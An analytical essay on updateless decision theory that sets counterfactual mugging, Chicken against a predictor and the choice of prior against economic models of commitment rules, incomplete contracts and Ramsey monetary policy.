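A cap on spending works in the savings model because the later self always wants to spend more than the earlier self would like. Amador and colleagues apply the same result to governments that value public spending more than their citizens do, where the best rule can be a limit on spending. They also model savers who can resist temptation with effort and whose temptation varies randomly in strength. The best rule still assigns the same spending and saving to everyone above some threshold. A cap can therefore work when the bias varies in size, as long as it is always in the same direction.

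The cross-branch effect has no fixed direction. A cap of zero on payments would solve both kinds of blackmail perfectly, but in the mugging it would rule out the payment that the earlier self wants. A higher cap would make no difference there, because the later self already pays nothing. A compromise would also fail in the mugging. A cap helps savers because spending slightly less than the later self would like is slightly better for the earlier self, but Omega rewards an agent that would pay the full $100 and gives nothing to one that would pay $60.

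The following invented example meets the conditions a cap requires. A homeowner's next repair calls for spending *s*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, in thousands of pounds. Spending *a* instead lowers the homeowner's utility by (*a* − *s*)². An insurer pays the bill and sets the premium in advance by predicting how much this homeowner would spend on each size of repair. Each extra unit of predicted average spending raises the premium enough to lower the homeowner's utility by 0.4.

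When something breaks, the later self has already paid the premium, so it spends *s*. The earlier self also counts the premium, so it wants to minimize (*a* − *s*)² + 0.4*a*, which gives *a* = *s* − 0.2. The gap is 0.2 for every size of repair, as in Holmström's delegation problem with *b* = 0.2. If the earlier self can only limit the later self's options, its best rule is a cap of 1.6, which binds for the largest 40% of repairs.

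Now suppose that half the repairs go through a shop, which offers a discount worth 0.4 in utility for each unit it expects the homeowner to spend. The earlier self then wants to spend *s* + 0.2 on these repairs. Across both kinds of repair, the earlier self's ideal for a repair of size *s* averages *s*, which is what the later self would choose anyway. If one rule has to cover both kinds, the best rule is therefore no restriction, even though the later self's choice differs from the earlier self's ideal by 0.2 every time. Limiting the later self's options can correct only its average bias, and here the opposite biases cancel out. If only a quarter of repairs go through the shop, the average gap is 0.1 and the best cap is 1.8.

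The economists' third result, that the best restriction is often a cap, therefore does not hold for updateless agents in general. It requires a family of problems in which the possible acts lie on a single scale and the cross-branch effect grows gradually along that scale. The effect must also push in the same direction on balance across the family, and the spread of cases must have the right shape, as it does for savers. Finally, something must prevent the earlier self from giving a separate instruction for each case. A homeowner that could follow the policy "spend *s* − 0.2" would not need a cap of 1.6.

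### Whether the later self is simply right

Someone who would refuse to pay Omega can object that none of this is bias. A saver who overspends has changed priorities, whereas the agent that has seen heads has the same priorities and one more true belief. On this view, the later self is right about which world it is in, and the earlier self preferred paying because it didn't yet know.

The first reply is that an updateless agent does not have a false belief about the coin. Suppose that after heads someone offers a bet on how the coin landed. The agent's answer affects only the heads term of its expected utility, so it bets on heads, like everyone else. It also uses what it has seen when it pays, because its policy is to pay on heads and not on tails. *Functional Decision Theory* similarly describes agents for whom an observation determines which of their possible outputs is up for decision,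 but does not change the probabilities they use to weigh those outputs. So the updateless agent knows that the coin landed heads, but unlike the updating agent, it still counts what its choice does in the case of tails.

This reply is strongest in counterfactual blackmail. The later self is right that the virus is out, but it faces that situation only because it would pay. Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent that refuses acts, in a sense, as if it could not tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was part of the blackmailer's prediction. The threat depends on how the agent would respond, so treating the virus as a settled fact leaves out the main reason to refuse.

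In the mugging, by contrast, the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent's policy is, so the policy does not affect whether the agent faces Omega's demand. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls cases like this "mixed-upside", meaning that the gain goes to other possible selves, which the deciding self no longer believes in. The claim that paying is worth more than refusing therefore depends entirely on the prior. An agent that cares only about the outcome in its own branch makes no mistake by refusing, and showing it the calculation again gives it no new reason to pay.

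The economists' use of "bias" does not settle the matter either. Amador and colleagues assume that commitment rules should be ranked by the earlier self's preferences, and they measure the later self's bias by its distance from those preferences. It is easy to see why a saver's earlier self should have the final say, since most people regard temptation as something to guard against. In the mugging, the later self has not given in to temptation, and the case for the earlier self rests on the prior alone.

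## When a complete plan removes the trade-off, and what brings it back

Neither the homeowner nor the saver would need a cap if the earlier self could give a separate instruction for each case. The saver's earlier self knows the right instruction for each shock, but only the later self sees which shock occurs. A tempted later self would follow the instruction for a larger shock than the one it had, and no outsider could prove that it cheated.

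In an updateless agent, the program that sees the observation also carries out the policy's instruction, without choosing again from a list, so the agent doesn't have to check up on anyone. Its policy can therefore name the earlier self's favourite act for each observation. The economists' first result then applies, and there is no trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Unlike the saver, the agent doesn't need an outsider to enforce the rule.

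### Fixing a policy without losing information

In the clinic example, committing to one act before the test is worth 5.6 if the doctor always treats and 7.8 if the doctor always waits. Committing to the policy of treating after a positive test and waiting after a negative one is worth 8.8, the same as deciding when the result comes back.

Economists know this equivalence well. *Thinking Ahead* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) quotes Ariel Rubinstein's remark that in standard problems it makes no difference whether a fully rational person plans for every possibility before the information arrives or decides afterwards. *A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues, 2013) adopts a version of this equivalence as an axiom. Someone who knows what they will learn in each state of the world should not care whether they choose after learning it or commit, state by state,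 to the payoff that their choice would have given them.

Where one branch affects another, as in the mugging, the plan does better than waiting. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts on how a limited agent could approximate updateless choice, similarly argues that when an agent's plan affects what it is likely to observe, a table of instructions can achieve more than choosing on the spot. So, judged by its prior, an agent with unlimited computing power never loses by committing to the best policy, and sometimes gains.

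Such an agent also has no use for a locked savings account. Dillenberger and colleagues assume that adding options to a menu never makes it worse. This assumption fails for a saver who would be tempted to withdraw money early, and for an updating agent that expects to meet Omega and wishes it could not refuse to pay. It holds for an updateless agent, which will pay whether or not it can refuse.

### Yudkowsky and Soto on avoiding information

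In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto argues that agents still face a basic trade-off between learning and the benefits of being updateless. His example is the version of the mugging that uses the trillionth digit of pi. Knowing the digit could help an agent in many situations, but an agent that might play Omega's game has a reason not to find out whether the digit is even, because once it knows, it may stop caring about the case it has ruled out.

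Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, objected in the comments that he did not recognize this as updatelessness. He wrote that an updateless agent just reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. He allowed an exception when another agent punishes it specifically for having learned something, and held that the punisher would have to lose by doing so.

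An invented example supports him. An agent faces the pi version of the mugging and also a quiz that pays $50 for correctly saying whether the digit is odd or even. Omega takes a binding answer before it announces the digit.

| Agent | From Omega, on average | From the quiz, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating, computes the digit first | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Updating, avoids computing the digit | $450 | $25 | $475 |
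| Updateless, computes the digit first | $450 | $50 | $500 |

Not learning the digit helps only an agent that would refuse Omega after learning that the digit is even. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, paying $1 to keep the experimenters from showing what is in the closed box helps only an agent that would take both boxes after seeing it. An updateless agent could look inside for free and still take only the closed box.

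Soto replied that he agreed, and that he had described the agent as scared of information only for illustration. He meant to ask whether an agent should let a later act *depend* on a fact. More dependence lets the agent respond better in some situations and lets others exploit it in some. He argued that no rule answers this question for every prior, so agents with different priors will answer it differently, and each has to do so in advance. His post also considers the obvious remedy of learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, they have already influenced the agent. If it doesn't, the decision follows from the prior, and the agent is simply being updateless.

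Yudkowsky is right that ignorance has no value in itself to an agent with a complete policy. Such an agent can use the digit in the quiz and disregard it when Omega asks. Soto acknowledges in a footnote that an agent that knew exactly when the digit would be useful could plan for those occasions and keep its other behaviour independent of the digit. He adds that agents usually have little idea which situations they will face or which facts will matter in them.

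The two therefore describe different agents. For an agent that can work out the best policy from its prior, the prior settles every question of dependence, so no trade-off remains. Soto's question is hard for an agent that must answer it before thinking through the cases. His reply also raises a separate worry that the prior itself may be bad, which no amount of computing power can fix.

### Plans too long to write, and calculations that teach

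Policies soon become too long to write out. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations could end up with any of 1,024 records. If it then chooses between two acts, it has about 10^308 policies to compare. With 300 observations, a single policy would need more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

The length of a complete plan is not a problem by itself in the clinic, because the doctor can decide each case when it comes up and still do what the earlier self would want. Even in the mugging, the agent can keep its prior, wait until Omega asks, and then calculate what the best policy prescribes on heads, without writing the policy out beforehand.

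But this remedy requires calculation, and an agent learns from calculating. By the time Omega asks, the agent may have computed the digit of pi, and it needs to know which of its results it may use when it goes back to the prior. Diffractor distinguishes plannable observations, for which an agent can write an instruction in advance, from unplanned ones, for which it can't or didn't. To choose a policy, the agent has to estimate quantities such as how its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war. These estimates influence what it does, just as observations do, but the policy has no entries for them. The agent could add entries, but it would need further estimates to choose the larger policy.

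*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, by Scott Garrabrant, isolates the difficulty in an example. An agent can take $5 or $10. It knows a bit *b*, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that a much more powerful predictor does not know. If *b* is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken $5 had *b* been 0. The best policy is to take $5 when *b* is 0 and $10 when *b* is 1. With a $100 reward, this policy is worth $57.50 on average.

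An agent that learns from experience ends up with only $10 almost every time. When *b* is 0, it cannot get the reward, so it has no reason to accept less money, and when *b* is 1, it has no control over what it would have done at 0. If the agent observes *b*, it can avoid this by choosing its policy from its prior over *b*. Garrabrant wrote that nobody knew how to do the same when *b* is the result of a calculation. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* doesn't start from a Bayesian prior that the agent could return to. Diffractor's method had not solved this problem by 2024. It could not yet run on a logical inductor, and Diffractor thought the assumptions behind its proof were worryingly strong.

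### What a short rule costs

If the earlier self can't write down the best plan, it again faces the economists' choice between commitment and flexibility. Suppose an agent will receive requests for $100, and only the later self can do the long calculation needed to tell what kind of request each one is. Of every 100 requests, 30 offer something worth $300 and 60 offer something worthless. The other 10 come from Omega, whose requests depend on whether a digit is odd or even, which the earlier self considers equally likely. Under the prior, a policy of paying Omega gains $900 per request, since for each $100 payment there is an equally likely case in which Omega pays $1,000.

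An updating later self would buy the good offers and refuse every other request, including Omega's. The alternative is a rule to pay every request. The table gives the average value per request, first for this mix and then for one in which Omega sends only 2 of every 100 requests and worthless offers make up the difference.

| Instruction | Omega sends 10% of requests | Omega sends 2% of requests |
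|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega and buy only the good offers | $150 | $78 |
| Pay every request | $90 | $10 |
| Let the updating later self decide | $60 | $60 |

If the earlier self can give the first instruction, it has no reason to consider the other two. If it can't, it should commit when Omega's requests are more than one ninth as common as worthless offers, and leave the decision open when they are rarer. As in the savings model, disagreement favours commitment and useful information favours discretion. Here the disagreement is the cross-branch effect, and the information is useful because the earlier self hasn't done the calculation.

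The earlier self could improve on both rules by writing "work out what kind of request this is, and pay if it is like Omega's". This short program would replace a long table and, in this example, do as well as the full plan. It works only if the earlier self can say what counts as "like Omega's" for requests it has never examined.

### Handing control to a stronger reasoner

Garrabrant argues that writing such a program is a different task from choosing a policy. In the simple models where theorists can define updatelessness, the agent starts out knowing all of mathematics and after that learns only from observations, so it is as capable at the beginning as it will ever be. One can regard this initial agent as the only agent. It chooses a function from observations to acts, and its later selves follow the function without having to think.

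When an agent learns mathematics over time, its later selves reason better than its early self. The early self is too small to hold a policy covering every result they might reach, so it chooses a complicated program for them to run. An agent that is updateless about observations hands control to a simple policy it understands, but one that is updateless about logic has to hand control to a more powerful reasoner it doesn't understand. Garrabrant places this among the problems of "robust delegation", in which a limited agent, usually a human, tries to get a more powerful one, usually an AI, to do its bidding.

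He adds that an agent's past and future selves never come into conflict only if a single centre of control governs all of them. That centre must be simple enough for the earliest self to follow, and the most capable later self must still work on its behalf.

This resembles Holmström's boss and subordinate, but Garrabrant's early agent knows much less than the boss. The boss finds the best cap by working out what the subordinate will choose after each shock. The early agent would have to predict the conclusions of a better reasoner, and if it could, it would hardly need that reasoner.

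One response, proposed by a commenter on Soto's post, is for the agent to update on everything it computes and stay updateless only about what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it loses in games like the pi version of the mugging. The commenter expected these games to be rare. Soto doubted that anyone can draw a sharp line between computing and observing, and he expected bargaining among agents to produce many situations with the same structure as the mugging.

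The economists' first result therefore holds fully for an agent that can foresee every observation and has ample computing power. A limited agent gets the same benefit for the part of its policy it can compute from its prior. In the rest of its policy, the trade-off returns for acts that affect other branches.

### Economic models without an all-knowing planner

Economists have argued over a similar question about why contracts leave things out. *Satisficing Contracts* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2009) describes two generations of theories. In the first, the parties are fully rational, but they cannot describe some events in a contract or prove to a court that they happened. Maskin and Tirole replied in 1999 that fully rational parties may be able to get around this with schemes that lead them to reveal what happened. In the second, the parties leave things out because writing and thinking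 take time, or because they lack the words. An all-knowing planner has little reason to leave gaps in a contract, just as Yudkowsky's agent has no reason to leave gaps in its policy.

*Satisficing Contracts* builds on the model in *Thinking Ahead*, in which a single person does best with an incomplete plan despite having no bias. The person can start a project now, and one period later the world will be in one of *N* equally likely states. Each state offers a safe action with a known return *S* and a risky one whose return the person can learn only by thinking, which takes time. Thinking ahead lets the person act promptly when the state arrives but delays the start of the project.

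With a single state, the person should always plan ahead. With a few, the best approach may be to think through them one at a time and start as soon as the news is good enough. If thinking is quick enough to be worth doing at all, the person should start at once and think on the spot when

*N* ≥ δ*S*/(δ*S* − *I*),

where *I* is the cost of the project and δ is the value now of one unit received next period. If the project costs 80 and the safe return is 100, worth 90 today, nine states are enough to make planning ahead a waste of time. If it costs 60, three are enough. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud also show that someone who plans ahead should start with the states that are most likely or pay best.

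This person loses only time by leaving gaps in the plan, because the later self wants the same things and will fill them in as the earlier self would. An updateless agent that leaves a gap may also lose a cross-branch effect. It would have to add decisions where that effect could be large to Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's list, even if those decisions are unlikely to come up. Omega's requests are the rarest kind in both columns of the table above, but a policy for them is worth more per request than anything else the earlier self could work out.

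The contracting model does include disagreement. Two parties each need time to think, and they leave some events out of the contract even though they could foresee and describe them and a court could enforce the terms. If such an event occurs, one party has the right to decide what to do. Parties whose aims conflict more write more detailed contracts, and Bolton and Faure-Grimaud find that these contracts tend to be more detailed than would be best for both parties jointly. The excess detail comes from bargaining, and an earlier self does not bargain with a later self that doesn't exist yet. But the link between conflict and detail should carry over, because an earlier self has more reason to spell out its instructions where the later self would depart from them.

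In other economic models, the rule itself is limited. In Shavell's *Optimal Discretion in the Application of Rules* (2007), discretion is useful because the people who apply a rule can act on information that the rule leaves out, but risky because their aims may differ from society's. In Ellison and Holden's *A Theory of Rule Development* (2013), the rule-maker knows the best action for every case but can't fully communicate it, so it uses past cases as examples to define broad or narrow rules. How well the rules work then depends on which cases happen to come up first. An updateless agent has nearly the opposite problem, because it can give itself any instruction it can formulate but often doesn't know the best action.

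An earlier self that can't list the right acts might set its later self a goal instead. Halac and Yared, in *Instrument-Based vs Target-Based Rules*, compare rules about what a biased, better-informed agent does with rules about the outcomes it gets. Rules about outcomes are better if and only if the agent's information is precise enough. This seems to favour setting a goal for a later self that has calculated a great deal. But a rule about outcomes works only if someone can check the outcome, and when the digit is even, the agent never receives the $1,000 that justifies paying Omega.

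*Rules vs. Discretion Under Computability Constraints* (Koppl 2017) starts from a standard model of monetary policy by Robert Barro and David Gordon and requires everyone in it to reason in ways that a computer program could carry out. If the central bank uses its discretion, the bank and the public can't outguess each other, and no rational procedure guarantees that their expectations will converge. If the bank follows a rule, expectations converge and both sides face less uncertainty. The savings model doesn't provide this reason to prefer rules, since nobody in it is trying to predict the saver. Koppl's result doesn't solve Garrabrant's problem, which arises for a single agent with no one to outguess.

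Models with thinking costs explain the gaps in an updateless agent's policy better than the savings model does. The agent leaves gaps because it can't work out the best plan, although it could enforce any plan. The saver already knows the best plan but can't enforce it. The savings model better explains why gaps can be harmful, because the saver's later self fills them in differently from how the earlier self would.

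All these models give the earlier self more knowledge than Garrabrant's early agent has. The person in *Thinking Ahead* hasn't yet worked out which action is best, but starts with a probability that the risky one will turn out better and knows how long finding out is likely to take. Someone who knows these odds can calculate how much to leave undecided. An early agent that delegates to a stronger reasoner would have to guess them, including the odds that the reasoner will reach conclusions the agent can't yet understand.

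## Which prior to judge from

Every calculation so far has started from a given prior: a fair coin, a digit equally likely to be odd or even, one request in ten from Omega. An early agent that has to guess these numbers may guess badly. The economists' fourth result gives it little help, because the earlier self in their model calculates the best rule from a distribution it takes as known, and the model leaves out the question of whether that self is the right one to calculate it.

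### What the saver takes for granted

A saver who is wrong only about the spread of the shocks will pick the wrong rule. The invented saver, whose shocks were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, did best by saving at least 44.4%. If the shocks are really spread evenly between 0.7 and 1.3, the average shock is still 1 and β is still 0.8, but the threshold θₚ falls from 1 to about 0.87 and the best minimum rises to 48%. The rule then binds for 72% of shocks instead of half.

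The best rule depends just as much on whose values rank the outcomes. The later self would do best, by its own values, with no rule. Someone who compromised by giving the future a weight of 0.9 would want a minimum of 40%. Amador and colleagues use the earlier self's values by assumption.

A saver can justify F with years of spending records, and the earlier self's view with the usual distrust of temptation. The obvious moment for the saver to judge from is just before the shock arrives. An updateless agent has no such records, since it may meet Omega only once in its life and never learn how common No-mega is. It also has no obvious moment to judge from, because "before the observation" could mean a minute before or a time when the agent had barely begun to think.

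### Three candidates

The simplest choice is the beliefs the agent held when it first adopted its policy. These are real beliefs that the agent can remember, but the date of adoption is arbitrary. An agent that computes a digit of pi on Monday, finds that it is even, and becomes updateless on Tuesday will refuse to pay Omega when the game depends on that digit. If it had become updateless before computing the digit, it would pay.

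The agent could instead go back to a more ignorant state. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example in which an early prior handles more cases than a late one. Omega flips a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. The coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first lets the agent watch some practice flips. Suppose the agent sees twenty heads in a row, which makes the chance of heads on the next flip 21/22.

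What the agent should do depends on how Omega makes its prediction. If the coin lands tails, Omega may ask whether the agent would have paid after those same twenty flips. Paying is then worth

1/22 × $100 − 21/22 × $10 = −$5,

so the agent should refuse. Or Omega may pay out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice flips it might have seen. In that case, being willing to pay after twenty heads also earns money when the practice flips go differently. Judged from before the practice flips, this willingness costs about $0.45 and brings in about $2.38, so the agent should pay.

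An agent that judges from the prior it held before the practice flips chooses correctly in both versions. An agent that adopts its policy after watching the flips refuses in both, because it now thinks tails is unlikely. Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent should use a piece of evidence exactly when Omega's prediction takes that evidence into account.

That argument favours going back as far as possible, but only if the early beliefs are any good. With the practice flips, the agent starts from a sensible prior over the coin's bias, but an agent that is still learning mathematics has no such starting point. The early beliefs of the algorithm in *Logical Induction* can be almost anything, because it has not had time to make them coherent, so Demski and colleagues regard the commitments those beliefs would favour as more or less arbitrary. The agent may also never have been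 in the state it wants to return to. In that state it would know the rules of Omega's game but not the digit, and it may have learned the digit years before it heard of Omega.

Even a coherent early prior can lead to bad choices if it is broad. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for behaving like updating agents everywhere else. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 1% chance of ending up there, and the lizards pay $100,000 to an agent whose policy on Earth is to refuse Omega. A policy of paying on Earth is worth 0.99 × $450, or about $446, while refusing is worth 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000. The agent therefore refuses, even after decades of evidence that it lives on Earth.

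A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since someone might avoid apples all their life in the belief that a god will reward them after death. Demski thought the problem was worse for updateless agents. In the lizard example, an updating agent stops considering the lizards once it finds itself on Earth, whereas an updateless agent keeps taking them into account. Another commenter pointed out that other worlds might punish whatever the lizards reward. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger, but doubted that everything would cancel out.

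One remedy Demski considers is to let the prior lag behind the agent's current beliefs. The agent might judge from the beliefs it held a year ago, and next year from the beliefs it holds today. It would then pay Omega for a recent coin toss and stop caring about lizards after a year on Earth. But suppose Omega asks for another $100 every week for the same toss, having promised to pay the agent every week if the toss had gone the other way. By the original prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first. The agent stops paying after a year, which its earlier self would want to prevent, so time inconsistency returns. Demski thinks many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week. He later admitted that the example persuades only readers who already share that feeling, and he does not fully endorse the lagging rule.

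The remaining candidate is the prior that the agent now thinks it should have had. It lets the agent discard lizards and half-formed mathematics without accepting every new fact as settled. But it also lets the agent's present self influence the choice of prior, which the other candidates were meant to prevent.

### Chicken against a predictor

The effect of the choice of prior is easiest to see in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Here the opponent moves first and the agent sees its move. Each driver gets +1 for daring against a driver who swerves, −1 for swerving against one who dares, −10 for a crash and 0 if both swerve. With probability *p* the opponent is stubborn and dares whatever the agent's policy is. Otherwise it is a predictor, which works out the agent's policy and makes its best reply.

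If the agent's policy is to dare whatever happens, an ordinary predictor swerves, since −1 is better than −10. The policy's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10) = 1 − 11*p*. If the policy is to do the opposite of the opponent, an ordinary predictor dares, knowing that the agent will swerve. The agent then gets −1 from either kind of opponent. Always daring is therefore better when 1 − 11*p* is more than −1, so when *p* is below 2/11, or about 18%.

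| Policy | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a stubborn opponent | Value if *p* = 0.05 | Value if *p* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | +1 | −10 | 0.45 | −2.30 |
| Do the opposite of the opponent | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An agent that starts from a prior of 0.05 commits to daring, and one that starts from a prior of 0.30 commits to giving way. Each considers the other's commitment a large mistake, since the first expects to lose 1.45 by switching and the second expects to lose 1.30.

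If the agent could watch many opponents drive before choosing, it could learn *p* and base its policy on the record. That would be sound as long as the ordinary predictors also took the record into account, as in the first version of the practice flips. Without a record, it is hard to say what the agent should do, because two sensible people would start from different estimates of *p*.

### Why expected utility cannot pick the prior

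The agent might hope to choose its prior as it chooses everything else, by asking which would serve it best. That attempt fails in five steps:

1. An updateless agent ranks policies by expected utility, and every expected utility comes from some prior.
2. To rank priors by how well they serve it, the agent has to compare the policies they lead to, which means computing more expected utilities.
3. For those it must use either one of the priors it is comparing or some other prior.
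4. If it uses one of the priors it is comparing, that prior wins or ties, because the policy it leads to is by definition the best one under it.
5. If it uses some other prior, it needs a reason to trust that one, and is back at the first step.

The table shows the fourth step. Under a prior of 0.05, daring scores 0.45 and giving way scores −1. Under a prior of 0.30, daring scores −2.30 and giving way scores −1. An agent judging from either prior cannot conclude that the other is better, and it can conclude that the other is worse only by assuming that its own prior is the right one to judge from.

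Averaging the two numbers still requires choosing a prior, because the weights are themselves a prior over priors, and the answer is just as sensitive to that choice. With equal weights, *p* is 0.175, just under the 2/11 threshold, so the agent dares. With 53% of the weight on the cautious number, *p* is about 0.183, so the agent gives way.

A bigger prior can also stop the agent from learning which of the smaller priors was right. In a discussion under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski considers an agent that gives even odds to puppies or rainbows being valuable and will find out which before it makes anything. Making rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and making puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Waiting for the answer and acting on it is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so here the updateless agent learns as it should.

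Now suppose that if rainbows are valuable, they are valuable everywhere, including in the branch where the agent finds out that puppies are what matters, and likewise for puppies. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, more than the 95 from following the evidence, so the agent makes rainbows whatever it learns. Demski calls hypotheses like these "nosy neighbours" and argues that they can spoil learning about priors in the same way. The commenter he was answering could see no sensible case of valuing one thing in a world where one values another, and Demski replied that such hypotheses are at least mathematically possible.

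Someone could also attack the fourth step. In Demski's essay, an imaginary critic holds that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. The critic cites a result by the philosopher Ben Levinstein that an agent tends to rate its own beliefs highest when it judges possible beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions. Demski answers that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write down in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are better than hers if he has seen more and she doesn't yet know what he thinks. In the same way, an agent can expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones.

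This answer is correct but incomplete for an updateless agent. Deferring to better-informed beliefs about the digit of pi amounts to updating on the digit, and an agent that does so refuses Omega's request. The agent has to defer to its later self about which prior was sensible, but not about which branch it is in. Demski's critic replies that the agent could treat the later beliefs as one more observation and plan for them in advance. Demski answers that a mind can't fully represent every state that a mind of its own size might reach.

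Demski ends up favouring a solution that judges priors by a standard other than expected utility. He notes that people who set up counterfactual mugging stipulate that the coin is fair, so they already assume that some prior is correct. Accuracy can't be the standard, since the most accurate belief after the toss is that the coin landed heads. He offers no replacement, but suggests that the possible worlds might bargain over the agent's policy, and that the bargain would determine each world's weight. A world that demanded as much as the lizards do might then get little. He acknowledges that the idea is rough, and that the heads branch has no reason to bargain in a one-off mugging, since it only loses. A bargain also requires specifying what each world gets if talks fail, and that choice would play part of the role that the prior used to play.

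### When a new possibility comes to mind

A prior can be wrong because it omits a possibility, and the probabilities it does contain don't show the error. Suppose it has never occurred to the agent that an opponent might dare regardless. The agent then has no probability for stubborn opponents, not even a low one. It expects always daring to be worth +1, commits to it, and then sees the opponent dare. This discovery is an example of awareness growth, in which an agent comes to conceive of a possibility it had never thought of.

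Macé, Clifton and Kollin use a similar game in *Open-minded updatelessness* to ask what an updateless agent should do next. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, which here leads to a crash. If it discovers a rule that forbids its planned move, it may not be able to keep to the plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done. According to LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the aim is to let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence.

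When the opponent dares, an updating agent acts on how likely the opponent is to be stubborn now. An ordinary predictor would have swerved against a policy of always daring, so the agent concludes that this one is stubborn, and swerves. An open-minded agent acts on how likely a stubborn opponent was before anyone moved. If it puts that probability at 0.30, it swerves too. If it puts it at 0.05, it keeps daring even though it can foresee the crash, because always daring was still worth 0.45 at the outset.

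The agent's choice then depends on how it arrives at 0.30 or 0.05. If it gave each kind of opponent an equal chance, *p* would be 1/2 and it would give way. Macé and colleagues call equal chances unrealistic and suggest thinking about how evolution or a similar process might have shaped the opponents. They also discuss reverse Bayesianism, the proposal that an agent should keep the relative odds of the possibilities it already knew about when it learns of a new one. If it thought rain twice as likely as snow, it should still think so after hearing of hail. The rule doesn't set the probability of hail, and in Chicken the agent's choice depends on the probability of the new possibility. Some philosophers reject the rule even for the old possibilities, because the discovery may itself be evidence about them.

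An opponent can take advantage of an open-minded agent. Suppose the agent would settle on 0.30 once it had thought of stubborn opponents. An ordinary predictor foresees that if it swerves, the agent won't think of stubborn opponents and will dare. It also foresees that if it dares, the agent will think of them and swerve. So the predictor dares, and the agent gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got +1 against the same opponent.

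Macé and colleagues define two versions of open-mindedness, which differ in how the agent responds to this danger. In the *ex ante* optimal version, meaning the one that is best as judged from the outset, the agent always follows the policy that the revised prior favours. In the unexploitable version, the agent does the same unless this would let an opponent profit by making it aware of something, in which case it keeps its old policy.

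With *p* at 0.30, no policy meets both standards. Always daring is the only unexploitable policy, but under the revised prior it is worth −2.30, compared with −1 for giving way. An agent that always dares therefore gives up an average of 1.30 to avoid losing 2 to ordinary predictors. When *p* is below 2/11, the conflict disappears because always daring is also the best policy under the revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer the *ex ante* optimal version. They argue that if the agent really believes its revised prior, it has already counted the losses to ordinary predictors and found them worth bearing.

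In the comments under *Open-minded updatelessness*, a critic raised a sharper version of the worry. Rivals who know that an agent is open-minded could do strange and threatening things so that it has to include such behaviour in its prior and then give in. Clifton replied that an agent aware of such rivals from the start would also have wanted to give in, so open-mindedness leaves it no worse off than full awareness would. The critic answered that the same could be said in defence of anyone who gives in to threats.

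Clifton's reply holds if the agent settles on the value of *p* it would have chosen in calm reflection. It fails if seeing a stubborn driver leads the agent to think that stubborn drivers were common all along. The definition allows this, because the agent judges what its old prior should have been using its current views, which include what it has just seen. A rival could then raise *p* simply by daring, which it could not do if the agent had fixed *p* beforehand.

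Dagon, another commenter, thought that the agent should have allowed for opponents it had misjudged. An agent that sets aside 20% probability for "something I haven't thought of", and expects such an opponent to be as dangerous as a stubborn one, would never commit to always daring in this game. Clifton agreed that this would lead to fewer bad commitments, but the allowance doesn't settle what the agent should do once it thinks of a specific possibility it had missed and 20% looks too high or too low.

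An open-minded agent may also decide to close its mind. Macé and colleagues think it would do so only if staying open took more computation, if it expected to drift towards beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others treated closed-minded agents differently. The last condition holds in Chicken with a predictor, because an agent that will never reconsider is easier to predict and gets more opponents to swerve.

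The economists' earlier self could never let its later self choose F in this way, because a tempted saver, asked what shocks it should have expected, would exaggerate them to justify spending more. An updateless agent's later self has no taste for overspending, but after the opponent dares, it has nine points to gain by swerving, and a higher *p* would justify that. To be safe, the agent needs principles for setting priors that it would apply in the same way whichever move they favoured. Macé and colleagues take such principles as given, and one of the commenters doubted that anyone has a usable set.

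### What is special about date zero?

Economists have met the same problem in monetary policy, though not in the savings model, because what people expect the government to do later affects what they do now. In an invented economy, inflation each period equals output, measured from its normal level, plus 0.9 times next period's inflation. The government wants output of 1 and inflation of 0, and its loss each period is (inflation)² + (output − 1)². It weights each period's loss 0.9 times as much as the previous period's.

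Higher inflation raises output in the same period, but if firms expect it, it lowers output in the period before. For most periods the two effects balance. At date zero, the first period of the plan, only the gain counts, because the period before is over. The best plan from date zero therefore sets inflation at about 0.61, then 0.24, then 0.09, and on towards zero. Once inflation is low, the government would like to start again with 0.61. Economists call this kind of plan Ramsey policy, after Frank Ramsey. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, trace the unease about it to writers such as Lars Svensson, who asked in 1999, "What is special about date zero?"

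Michael Woodford's answer was the "timeless perspective". The government should skip the opening burst and behave from the first day as the plan prescribes for the long run. It then follows the plan it would have made in the distant past, so no date is special. An updateless agent that judges from a very early state does something similar.

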